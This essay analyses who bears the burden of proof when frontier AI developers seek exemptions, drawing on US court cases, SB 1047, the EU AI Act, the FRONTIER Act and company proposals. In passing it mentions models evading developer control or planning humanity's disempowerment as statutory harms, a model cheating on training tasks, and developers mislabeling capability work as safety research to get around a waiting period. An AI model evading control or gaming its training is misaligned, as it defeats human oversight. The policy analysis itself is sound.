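# The burden of proof for exemptions from restrictions on frontier AI models

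## Restrictions, exemptions and the burden of proof

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments already require the developers of some such models to report on them and test them, and some researchers have proposed also requiring official consent to train or release certain models. A restriction is a rule that forbids or limits a model's training, capability or release. An exemption, which EU law calls a derogation, is permission in a particular case to do what a restriction forbids. Strict restrictions tend to need exemptions because the people who write them cannot foresee every case and would rather not block a project that does little harm or a great deal of good.

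A public body, here called the authority, then has to decide whether a project deserves an exemption, often without being sure. The party that asks for the exemption, normally the developer, is called the applicant. The rules on the burden of proof determine who must provide evidence, how convincing it has to be, and who loses if the question remains open.

### What a restriction may forbid

A restriction on training limits how a developer may build a model. The simplest example is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations a training run may use. A restriction on capability forbids models that can do a particular thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network without human help, regardless of the size of the training run. A restriction on release allows the developer to build the model but controls what the developer may do with it afterwards. For example, a law might forbid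 a developer to publish a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and run the model.

Lawmakers worry about what AI models can do, but capability is hard to write into a rule. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even deployed it. Governments have therefore used the number of operations in a training run as a rough proxy for risk. This affects exemptions because an applicant that wants to exceed a training cap has to argue about a model that does not exist yet, while one that wants to publish a finished model can give it to the authority for testing.

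In a hypothetical example of such an argument, a law caps every training run at 10^25 operations, and a developer asks to use 10^26 to train a model that would find and repair flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids run on. These sizes are realistic. On Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the cap would have ruled it out, and the developer's model would need about five times as much computing as GPT-4.

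### Exemption, authorisation and threshold

In the invented law the ban comes first, and a separate clause lets the authority lift it for a particular run. That is what makes the developer's request a request for an exemption. A different legislature might let anyone train above 10^25 operations who first obtained a permit. The permit would then be an authorisation, which everyone covered by the rule must have before acting, and its holder would not be an exception to anything. Belfield describes a scheme like this, in which regulators approve particular frontier runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Or the legislature might set its cap at 10^27. The hospital-software run would then fall below the threshold, and the developer would need nobody's consent. (The figure of 10^26 that Belfield discusses is a threshold too, but crossing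 it brings extra scrutiny rather than a ban.)

An exemption from a ban and an authorisation under a permit scheme have much the same immediate effect on a developer, which in either case may not start a run until an official agrees. But a permit scheme presupposes that runs of this size are acceptable if they meet certain conditions, whereas a ban presupposes that they should not normally happen. Under a ban, the applicant therefore has to explain why its case is different, and often why it cannot reach its goal within the rule. A legislature can write the same demand into a permit scheme, so the label alone is not enough to tell what an applicant has to show.

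The label matters more when the law doesn't specify who must prove what, because courts then look at how the legislature arranged its text. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). Knolls, a contractor that designs naval nuclear reactors, had to cut staff. It told its managers to score people on qualities such as "flexibility", and laid off 31 employees, of whom 30 were at least 40 years old. Federal law prohibits age discrimination and, in a separate provision, exempts employers that acted on reasonable factors other than age. An appeals court had made the workers prove that the scoring was unreasonable. The Supreme Court put that burden on the employer, relying on a convention Justice Holmes had stated in 1910 that those who claim an exception to a statute must prove it. Knolls had argued that the clause was part of the definition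 of discrimination. That would have left the burden with the workers, since people who allege a violation normally have to prove every element of it.

The same court applied the convention again in 2025 in *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, a dispute about a retirement plan. The prohibition in that case began with "except as provided in" and the number of another section, but the claimants still did not have to address the exemptions in their complaint. The statute has more than 20 exemptions, and as Ronald Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation*, it would make no sense to require a claimant to disprove each one in every case.

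If a court read the invented law in this way, the developer would have to show that its run qualifies for the exemption. If the dispute were over whether a run had exceeded 10^25 operations, the authority would have to show that it had, because the threshold is part of the prohibition. The burden is less predictable for authorisations. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that, under the statute governing formal hearings before US federal agencies, the party that proposes an order bears the burden. A developer asking for a permit would probably count as that party. But if a legislature wrote that the authority must issue the permit unless it finds the run unsafe, the authority would start with the burden. All of this is American law, and Congress can assign the burden differently if it makes its intention clear.

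### Producing evidence and persuading

*Greenwich Collieries* also distinguished two duties that lawyers had long called the "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a point to be considered at all. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the decision-maker remains unconvinced after all the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court traced the distinction to a Massachusetts judgment of 1833, under which a party that presents enough evidence to support its case requires its opponent to answer with evidence, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. In the hospital-software application, the developer might submit test results suggesting that no smaller model finds the flaws. Anyone who opposed the exemption would then need to provide contrary evidence, such as the name of a tool that does find them. If the authority still could not tell who was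 right, the developer would lose because it bears the burden of persuasion.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides who wins. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Schaffers, a Maryland couple, challenged their school district's teaching plan for their son Brian and asked the district to pay for his private school. According to Quimbee's *Schaffer v. Weast*, a summary for law students, a federal court overturned an administrative judge's first decision and told the judge to place the burden of persuasion on the district. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. An appeals court then moved the burden to the parents, as the party seeking relief, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. If either side's evidence had been clearly better, that side would have won under either rule.

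This kind of doubt is common with frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI switched on extra safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they were needed. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. Both companies could test a finished model, whereas an authority judging a training run that has not started would have less evidence.

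The burden of production matters much earlier in a dispute, mostly because litigation is expensive. Justice Samuel Alito described the problem in a separate opinion in *Cunningham*, which the pensions consultancy October Three quotes. Once a claim survives the first attempt to dismiss it, he wrote, the parties must disclose their evidence to each other, which is so expensive that defendants often settle cases they expect to win. The court as a whole took this concern seriously and, Mann reports, suggested that a judge could require the claimant to answer a claimed exemption with specific facts before the case goes further.

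Testing would cost money in the hospital-software case too. Someone would have to obtain models below the cap, run them on hospital software and pay specialists to check whether they could do the job. If the developer carries the burden of production, it pays for that work, and the authority may reject an application without it. If the authority carries the burden, the public pays, and an authority with no testing budget may have to concede the point.

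### How sure the authority must be

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before treating a point as proved. The ordinary standard in American civil cases is "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, and a stricter one is "clear and convincing evidence". In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor argued that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay. The trial court ruled against the company because it had not proved the exemption by clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the ordinary standard applied and sent the case back. It explained that courts apply a higher standard when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases of unusually coercive government action, such as taking away a person's citizenship. The workers had pointed out that the employer controlled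 much of the evidence, but the Court did not consider this a reason to raise the standard. A legislature that wants AI developers to meet a stricter test should therefore write it into the statute.

The court defended the ordinary standard because it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. An authority can err by granting an exemption it should have refused or by refusing one it should have granted. A stricter standard for the applicant reduces wrongful grants but increases wrongful refusals.

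A higher standard of proof also makes the burden of persuasion matter more often. Let *p* be the authority's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the exemption is justified, and let *s* be the standard of proof. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion, the authority grants the exemption only when *p* > *s*. If the authority must instead prove that the exemption is unjustified, it refuses only when 1 − *p* > *s*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *s*. Who bears the burden therefore changes the outcome when *p* is anywhere from 1 − *s* to *s*. If *s* is 0.5, that range is a single point, where the evidence is exactly balanced. If *s* is set at 0.75 for illustration, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and includes most cases that anyone would call doubtful.

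A presumption is a conclusion that the decision-maker must draw unless a party proves otherwise. One of the claimants in *Greenwich Collieries*, Andrew Ondecko, had mined coal for 31 years and had to show, among other things, that his work had caused his lung disease. Regulations presumed this for any miner with the disease who had worked in the mines for at least ten years, and the judge relied on that presumption. The judge decided whether Ondecko had the disease, and whether it totally disabled him, under a Labor Department rule that favored the claimant when the evidence was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule because it shifted the burden of persuasion to the party opposing benefits. An AI law could similarly presume that no other tool is adequate once the developer has shown that a list of named tools failed. The developer would still have to prove the failures,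 and an opponent could still rebut the presumption by producing a tool that works.

### Safe enough, and necessary

An exemption clause may require the applicant to prove that the activity is safe enough. In proposals about frontier AI, the applicant would usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Belfield suggests that regulators might require one before a training run, much as they do for nuclear power plants. It would probably cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the developer's information security and its plans for testing. Belfield's list does not include whether anyone needs the training run. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also expects developers to make the safety case.

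That is a separate thing to prove: that no satisfactory alternative exists. A satisfactory alternative is another way of reaching the applicant's legitimate purpose that is good enough and breaches the restriction less or not at all. The Knolls layoffs show how much difference this extra requirement can make. When the appeals court first heard the case it ruled for the workers, because the company could have used a scoring procedure with more safeguards against managers' bias. Hearing it again under a test of mere reasonableness, the court accepted that there may have been other reasonable ways to choose whom to lay off, and ruled for Knolls because the way it had chosen was not unreasonable. (The Supreme Court later set that second ruling aside because the appeals court had put the burden on the workers.)

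The hospital-software model could pass either test and fail the other. It might be safe in the developer's hands but unnecessary, because models under the cap already find the same flaws. Or it might be the only way to find them but too dangerous to train, since an attacker who stole it could use it to find flaws too. The two tests also require different evidence. To judge safety, the authority has to consider one proposed model, which the developer knows better than anyone. To judge whether there are alternatives, it has to consider every tool, team of specialists and smaller model that might do the work, many of them held by other companies. A legislature can assign the two burdens separately, for instance by making the developer prove safety and leaving opponents to name an alternative.

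## What AI laws, bills and company commitments require for an exemption

Lawmakers have written far more about whether an AI model is safe than about whether anyone needs it. Several laws and bills, along with proposals from two leading AI companies, let a developer avoid a duty or a limit by showing that its model is safe enough. None of them requires the developer to show that a smaller model or another tool could not do the same job. Most of the provisions either excuse a developer from precautions or leave it unrestricted until the government establishes a danger, rather than exempting it from a ban.

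### California's limited duty exemption

The closest thing to a general exemption for frontier models was in a California bill that never became law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer also could not have started training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A developer whose model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" would have been exempt from all of these requirements.

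A model qualified for the exemption only if it had no hazardous capability. The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable certain harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. But a capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model.

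Drafts before June 2024 required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes that people might make after training. On 5 June the legislature softened the test to "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to one, which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The change mattered because the developer could claim the exemption before training, when it had no model to test. The new test let the developer admit that a small chance remained, whereas one credible scenario could have defeated its claim under the old test. Neither version specified how large the remaining chance could be.

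A model could also qualify by comparison, if its general capability was no greater than that of a smaller model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or of another model that already had an exemption. The developer then did not have to prove directly that its own model lacked hazardous capabilities. But one mistaken exemption could lead to others, since developers could use each exempt model as the comparison for the next.

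The developer decided whether its own model qualified. It had to follow the applicable official guidance and industry practice, then send its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made a mistake in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary requirements. The developer therefore had something like a burden of production, because it had to state its grounds but did not have to persuade anyone before training began. The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties afterwards. So although the test was demanding, training would probably have gone ahead in a doubtful case.

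Suppose the hospital-software run from the previous section goes slightly over 10^26 operations. The developer would struggle to claim the exemption, which was for harmless models, because attackers could exploit the same capability that makes the model useful. The bill did not let the developer argue that the benefits justified the danger or that no safer tool existed.

Later amendments removed the exemption before the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

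### Presumptions and derogations in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has an authority decide on exemptions. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Act classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider does not need anyone's consent to train or release the model.

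Article 52 allows the provider to contest the classification. When it notifies the European Commission of the model, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if it concludes that they are not "sufficiently substantiated" and that the provider has not demonstrated that the model doesn't present such risks. The provider therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission remains unsure. The Act doesn't define how much substantiation is sufficient. For the hospital-software model, which is ten times over the EU figure, the Commission would consider how dangerous the model is but would have no reason to consider whether a smaller one could do the same job.

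The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act, reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The provider picks a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must not create materially different ways of causing serious harm or have any known difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. The provider must also know the reference model well, which is harder if a competitor built it. A provider that meets these conditions can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires. However, two models with the same scores can still differ in dangerous abilities that no benchmark measured.

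The same code also lets a provider go without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call, and could not appoint any. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable. Of all these instruments' provisions, this one comes closest to the requirement that no satisfactory alternative exists. The provider proves that no suitable evaluator was available by showing that it searched. However, it does not have to search for another way to achieve the model's purpose.

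Article 46 of the AI Act also contains a derogation in the ordinary legal sense, though it covers "high-risk" systems rather than frontier models as such. AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices normally have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. A national market surveillance authority may, on a "duly justified request", let a particular system into use while the assessment is still under way, but only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exemption applies only to the procedure.

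Article 46 does not expressly require the applicant to prove that no approved system would meet the need. An authority would probably ask about this anyway, because it would be hard to call the reasons exceptional if a suitable system were already on sale. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may use a system first and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

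### The proposed American ban

The strictest American proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

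Their summary lists no exceptions to either restriction, even for safety research or government projects. After the pause, the agency's review could work as an authorisation, with developers submitting models for approval. Sanders and Casar describe its purpose as safe and secure development and deployment, which suggests that developers would have to address safety. They do not say who would bear the burden of proof, how strong the proof would have to be, or whether the agency would consider alternatives.

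Even this ban would need something like an exemption. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. To remove a capability, engineers have to work on the system and then run it again to check that the capability is gone. The bill's sponsors want prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, so these engineers would want the law to permit their work explicitly.

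Many disputes would instead be about the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would count a system as superintelligent if it matched human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer that wanted to stay outside the ban would therefore have to consider how others might modify its model, much as in California.

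In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system met this definition. An agency reviewing a model in advance would not normally have to meet that standard. The agency could therefore refuse to approve a model because of the same uncertainty that could lead a jury to acquit a developer charged with building superintelligence.

### When the government has to prove danger

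By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would by default let developers train and release frontier models without asking for permission. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire auditors, and licensed "independent verification organizations" would also assess the very largest. The government could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on grounds of catastrophic danger only if the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

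The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore defend its model by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not if the only other source were a rival's chatbot.

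The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and with or without a technical assessment. The developer could then request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary would also decide the outcome. The bill's definitions do not include "adequate evidence", but federal procurement rules use the phrase for the temporary suspension of a contractor. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred, which is a weaker standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. If courts read the bill the same way, the government's burden of proof would be light.

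The Secretary would first have to justify an order in a hearing within the Commerce Department. A developer that lost could go to court only after the Secretary had issued a final order, and would have to convince the judge that the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

Once an order was in force, the developer could apply to have it fully or partly lifted. Partly lifting an order is the closest the FRONTIER Act comes to granting an exemption. For instance, if an order stopped all use of the hospital-software model, the developer might ask to keep running it on one isolated network to repair hospital systems. The Secretary would have to agree if that use would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not say who bears the burden of proof for these applications, and a court might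 well place it on the developer because the developer is asking for the change. But a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts, so a developer that couldn't prove its case could wait until the government had to prove that the order was still justified.

Alternatives matter little on either side. If the developer could remove the danger through some corrective action, the order would have to describe that action. But the Secretary could issue the order even if such action was available, so the Secretary would not have to prove that milder measures would fail. A court might still ask whether they would, because of constitutional limits on licensing.

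Under another part of the FRONTIER Act, verification organizations would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer of the hospital-software model could then argue that its work justifies some danger, which SB 1047 did not allow. However, the definition covers all of the model's benefits, not just what it adds beyond the next best option. Even if a much safer model could repair nearly as many flaws, the developer of the larger model could still count every repair as a benefit.

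The drafters also wrote one exception with a clear burden of proof, which applies to the verification organizations. If models that an organization had verified turned out not to have acceptable precautions, it would lose its license unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure came from the developer not making them. The organization could use its own reports as evidence, so it would be well placed to carry the burden.

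The word "imminent" restricts the government more than the standard of proof does. Even overwhelming evidence of a grave danger several years away would probably not justify an order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps in their precautions early. This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk rules that require developers to get approval to train or release a model, which would rule out a state ban with exemptions modeled on California's.

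The bill's prospects are uncertain. H.R. 9925 has a Democrat, Representative Lori Trahan, among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is still unclear how they will approach AI. Both American bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

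Anthropic has promoted a bill that would have made it harder for the government to stop a model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on a technology blog, describes a draft, later leaked, that the company was pitching to Congress in October 2026. By this account, only the Commerce Department could have acted, and it would have needed an order from a federal court in Washington to stop a model. The danger had to be imminent and to involve over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The harm threshold is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but under that act the Secretary could stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would have kept running until the department convinced a judge.

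### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly proposed a stronger role for the government, calling for mandatory testing and for an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The comparison leaves the burden of proof unclear. An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the safety rules before it may sell the design as certified. But an agency with the power to block dangerous models would first have to find that a model is dangerous.

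*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. According to a Japanese news report, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), two of them include powers to stop a project. One would let the authorities stop a model's release, training or internal use if it posed a risk that society could not accept. The other would let them stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level of capability without the safety and security measures set for that level. The power over capability levels would be easier to use because the authorities would need to show only that the model had reached the level and lacked a required measure. They would not have to estimate how likely a disaster was.

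On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. One of its two principles is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place." This puts the burden on the developer more clearly than Amodei's blocking powers do. If nobody could tell whether a new model's safeguards were sufficient, the developer could not go further under OpenAI's principle, but under a blocking power it could continue until the authorities acted.

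The statement doesn't name a body that would judge the demonstration or set a standard of proof. It proposes shared standards across the industry and acknowledges that applying them will take judgment. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can measure this during training with little effort, so establishing that a model had crossed a threshold would be fairly easy. But a perplexity score doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus the criteria on "monitorability", or how well people can keep track of what the model is doing.

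OpenAI's other principle would limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly with human wishes. A developer could not escape the limit by proving that its model was safe. OpenAI would let the limits rise for every developer as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, rather than exempt individual companies. Neither principle includes a test of whether a less capable model would serve the developer's purpose.

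Dario Amodei has proposed a temporary restriction on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in order to attack it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones to enhance future frontier models. The restriction would then end without the developer having to prove anything, unless a qualified agency extended it, which the agency could do substantially. The passage sets out neither what the agency would have to show for an extension nor any way for a developer to shorten the wait, for example in an emergency.

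Anthropic has not adopted this longer period for itself. Häggström criticizes Amodei for being unwilling to do so without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Anthropic did postpone the first and largest stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It plans to wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This cautious default puts the burden of proof on the case for going ahead, but Anthropic, which wants to go ahead, also decides whether that burden is met. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, but still believes that the company postponed something, because in October Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

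### Who decides what counts as safety research

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. During this waiting period, the company may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use, Mynavi News reports. The effect of the waiting period therefore depends on how Anthropic distinguishes between the two kinds of research.

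Much of the work could go in either category. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying to improve alignment by revising the data it uses for the first stage of training and its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Suppose a new model helps rewrite those tasks so that its successor stops cheating on them. The successor would be more honest and probably also better at finishing real work. An engineer could truthfully call the project alignment research even though it makes the next model more capable.

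The words "aimed at" make the purpose of the work decisive, and Anthropic knows its own purposes better than any outsider. A rule about effects would be harder to get around, but nobody can measure the effect on a successor that does not exist yet. A legislature could instead list the permitted work, such as testing the new model, looking for security flaws and building tools to monitor it. Such a list would probably exclude some useful safety research, but it would fit the reason for the wait, which is to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps to build the next one. Studying the model requires running it, but not using it to design training tasks for its successor.

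Someone also has to decide which work counts as safety research. According to Tech Trenches, an evaluator could do this under Amodei's essay, and the job might suit the outside evaluators now working inside the company. The blog objects that the essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14-day wait, recording which jobs used the new model, or publishing the record. The objection is fair, although mislabeling a project gains very little time when the wait is two weeks. A statutory wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, would give companies much more reason to call their work safety research. A law with such a wait should forbid all research use of the new model unless the developer shows someone outside the company that the work falls within the exception.

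The table sets out the burden, standard and role of alternatives in each instrument.

| Instrument and status | Default | Who must show what, and to whom | Standard of proof | Do alternatives matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of June 2024 (exemption later dropped, bill vetoed) | Safety duties before training, and no training if an unreasonable risk remains | Developer decides that its model has no hazardous capability and certifies this to a state office | "Reasonable assurance", with a safety margin | No |
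| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 (adopted 2024) | Extra duties above 10^25 operations | Provider shows the European Commission that the model presents no systemic risk | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | No |
| EU code of practice, "similarly safe or safer" models (voluntary) | Full evaluation, including by outsiders | Provider shows that the model is no riskier than a reference model | Benchmark scores no higher, and no foreseeable increase in risk | No, though a failed search for evaluators is a separate excuse |
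| EU AI Act, Article 46 (adopted 2024) | No sale or use before a conformity assessment | Applicant shows a national authority exceptional reasons, and the authority must find that the system meets the requirements | "Duly justified" request | Not expressly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in Sanders and Casar's summary (proposed) | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | No exceptions listed, and no burden assigned for the later model reviews | None given | Not mentioned |
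| FRONTIER Act (in House committee in September 2026) | Developers may train and release | Commerce Secretary shows an imminent catastrophic risk at a hearing in the department | "Adequate evidence" | No, an order may issue even if corrective action is available |
| OpenAI's principle on thresholds (company position) | No progress past a capability threshold | Developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards, to a body not named | None given | Not mentioned |
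| Amodei's powers to stop a model (proposed legislation) | Developers may proceed unless stopped | Authorities find an unacceptable risk, or a capability level without the required safeguards | None given in the summary by Mynavi News | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposed legislation) | No use of a new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Nobody, since the period ends by itself, but an agency may extend it | None given | Not mentioned |
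| Anthropic's 14-day wait (voluntary experiment) | No capability research with a new frontier model | Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research | None given | Not mentioned |

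## Who should bear the burden: the arguments

In a doubtful case, OpenAI's principle on capability thresholds would stop a developer, while the FRONTIER Act would let it continue. Which rule is better depends on who created the danger, who knows most about it and how serious a mistake would be. Once a legislature has passed a restriction, most arguments favor making the developer prove it deserves an exemption, though they are more convincing about safety than about alternatives.

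### The case for burdening the developer

The developer creates the risk, and the people a disaster would hurt had no say in the project. It seems unfair to make them, or an authority acting for them, prove that they are in danger. But some developers want to reduce a danger that somebody else created. In the hospital-software example, attackers already threaten hospital networks and will continue to do so if the authority refuses the exemption.

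The developer also knows most about the project. A company that has trained a model's predecessors can make the best-informed prediction of what the new one will do. The developer controls the security of the weights and decides who gets access. It has no such advantage in judging what other companies' tools can do.

The developer also gains from the exemption, while other people share the risk. That is a good reason for the developer to pay for the evidence and for the authority not to take its word. But hospitals and their patients would get much of the benefit of better hospital software. A developer that expects to earn only a tenth of what its model is worth to society may spend too little on evidence and abandon a project that deserved an exemption.

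Finally, the legislature has already judged the activity dangerous, so the applicant is claiming that its own case is different. Critics of this kind of burden point out that most technologies reached the market without prior proof of safety (American drug makers have had to provide it only since 1938), but that is an argument against passing the restriction at all. A better objection is that a cap on computing is crude and catches harmless models along with dangerous ones. The legislature's judgment therefore counts for less against a developer that wants to exceed a cap than against one that wants to build a model with a specifically forbidden capability.

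### The precautionary argument

Judge Christopher Weeramantry developed the argument from knowledge in 1995, in a dispute over French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1973 New Zealand had brought a case against France's atmospheric tests, and it wanted to reopen the case because France was now testing underground. The court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3, according to the United Nations' summary of the order, *Request for an Examination of the Situation*. The court's 1974 judgment had rested on France's promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, and underground tests did not break that promise.

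In his dissent, Weeramantry observed that a country that fears irreversible damage may struggle to prove it because the other side holds most of the information (International Court of Justice, 1995). According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa atoll and none at Fangataufa, where it had set off the larger explosions.

Weeramantry described two ways of handling the proof. Under the first, New Zealand had to make out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to establish the danger unless France answered it. Under the second, France had to prove that its tests were environmentally safe. He thought international law supported the second approach well enough for the court to use it, but he reached his conclusion under the first, finding that New Zealand had met its burden. He also relied on United Nations guidelines under which an environmental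 assessment should describe the practical alternatives to a project and their likely effects. This resembles a burden of production, since it requires information about alternatives but not proof that none would be adequate.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply his reasoning to AI. They argue that developers should fully understand the threat from their products before putting them on the market, so developers should bear the burden of proof. Their argument rests on the precautionary principle, which in the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay,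 the same court held that a precautionary approach does not necessarily reverse the burden.

An applicant for an exemption would bear the burden even if *Pulp Mills* is right. Weeramantry wanted someone to show a danger before the burden shifted, and a legislature that enacts a restriction has done something similar for the whole class of models. The comparison with nuclear tests is weaker in another way, because France had information about its test sites that it could have shared, whereas a developer planning an unprecedented training run may not know much about the result. In that case, the burden cannot make the developer disclose hidden evidence, although it may persuade the developer to do some research.

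### Weighing the two errors

These arguments are about who should prove the case, not how strong the proof should be. The error-cost rule determines both by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* again be the authority's confidence that the exemption is justified, *H* the loss from wrongly granting it, and *B* the loss from wrongly refusing it, which is mostly the benefits people would miss.

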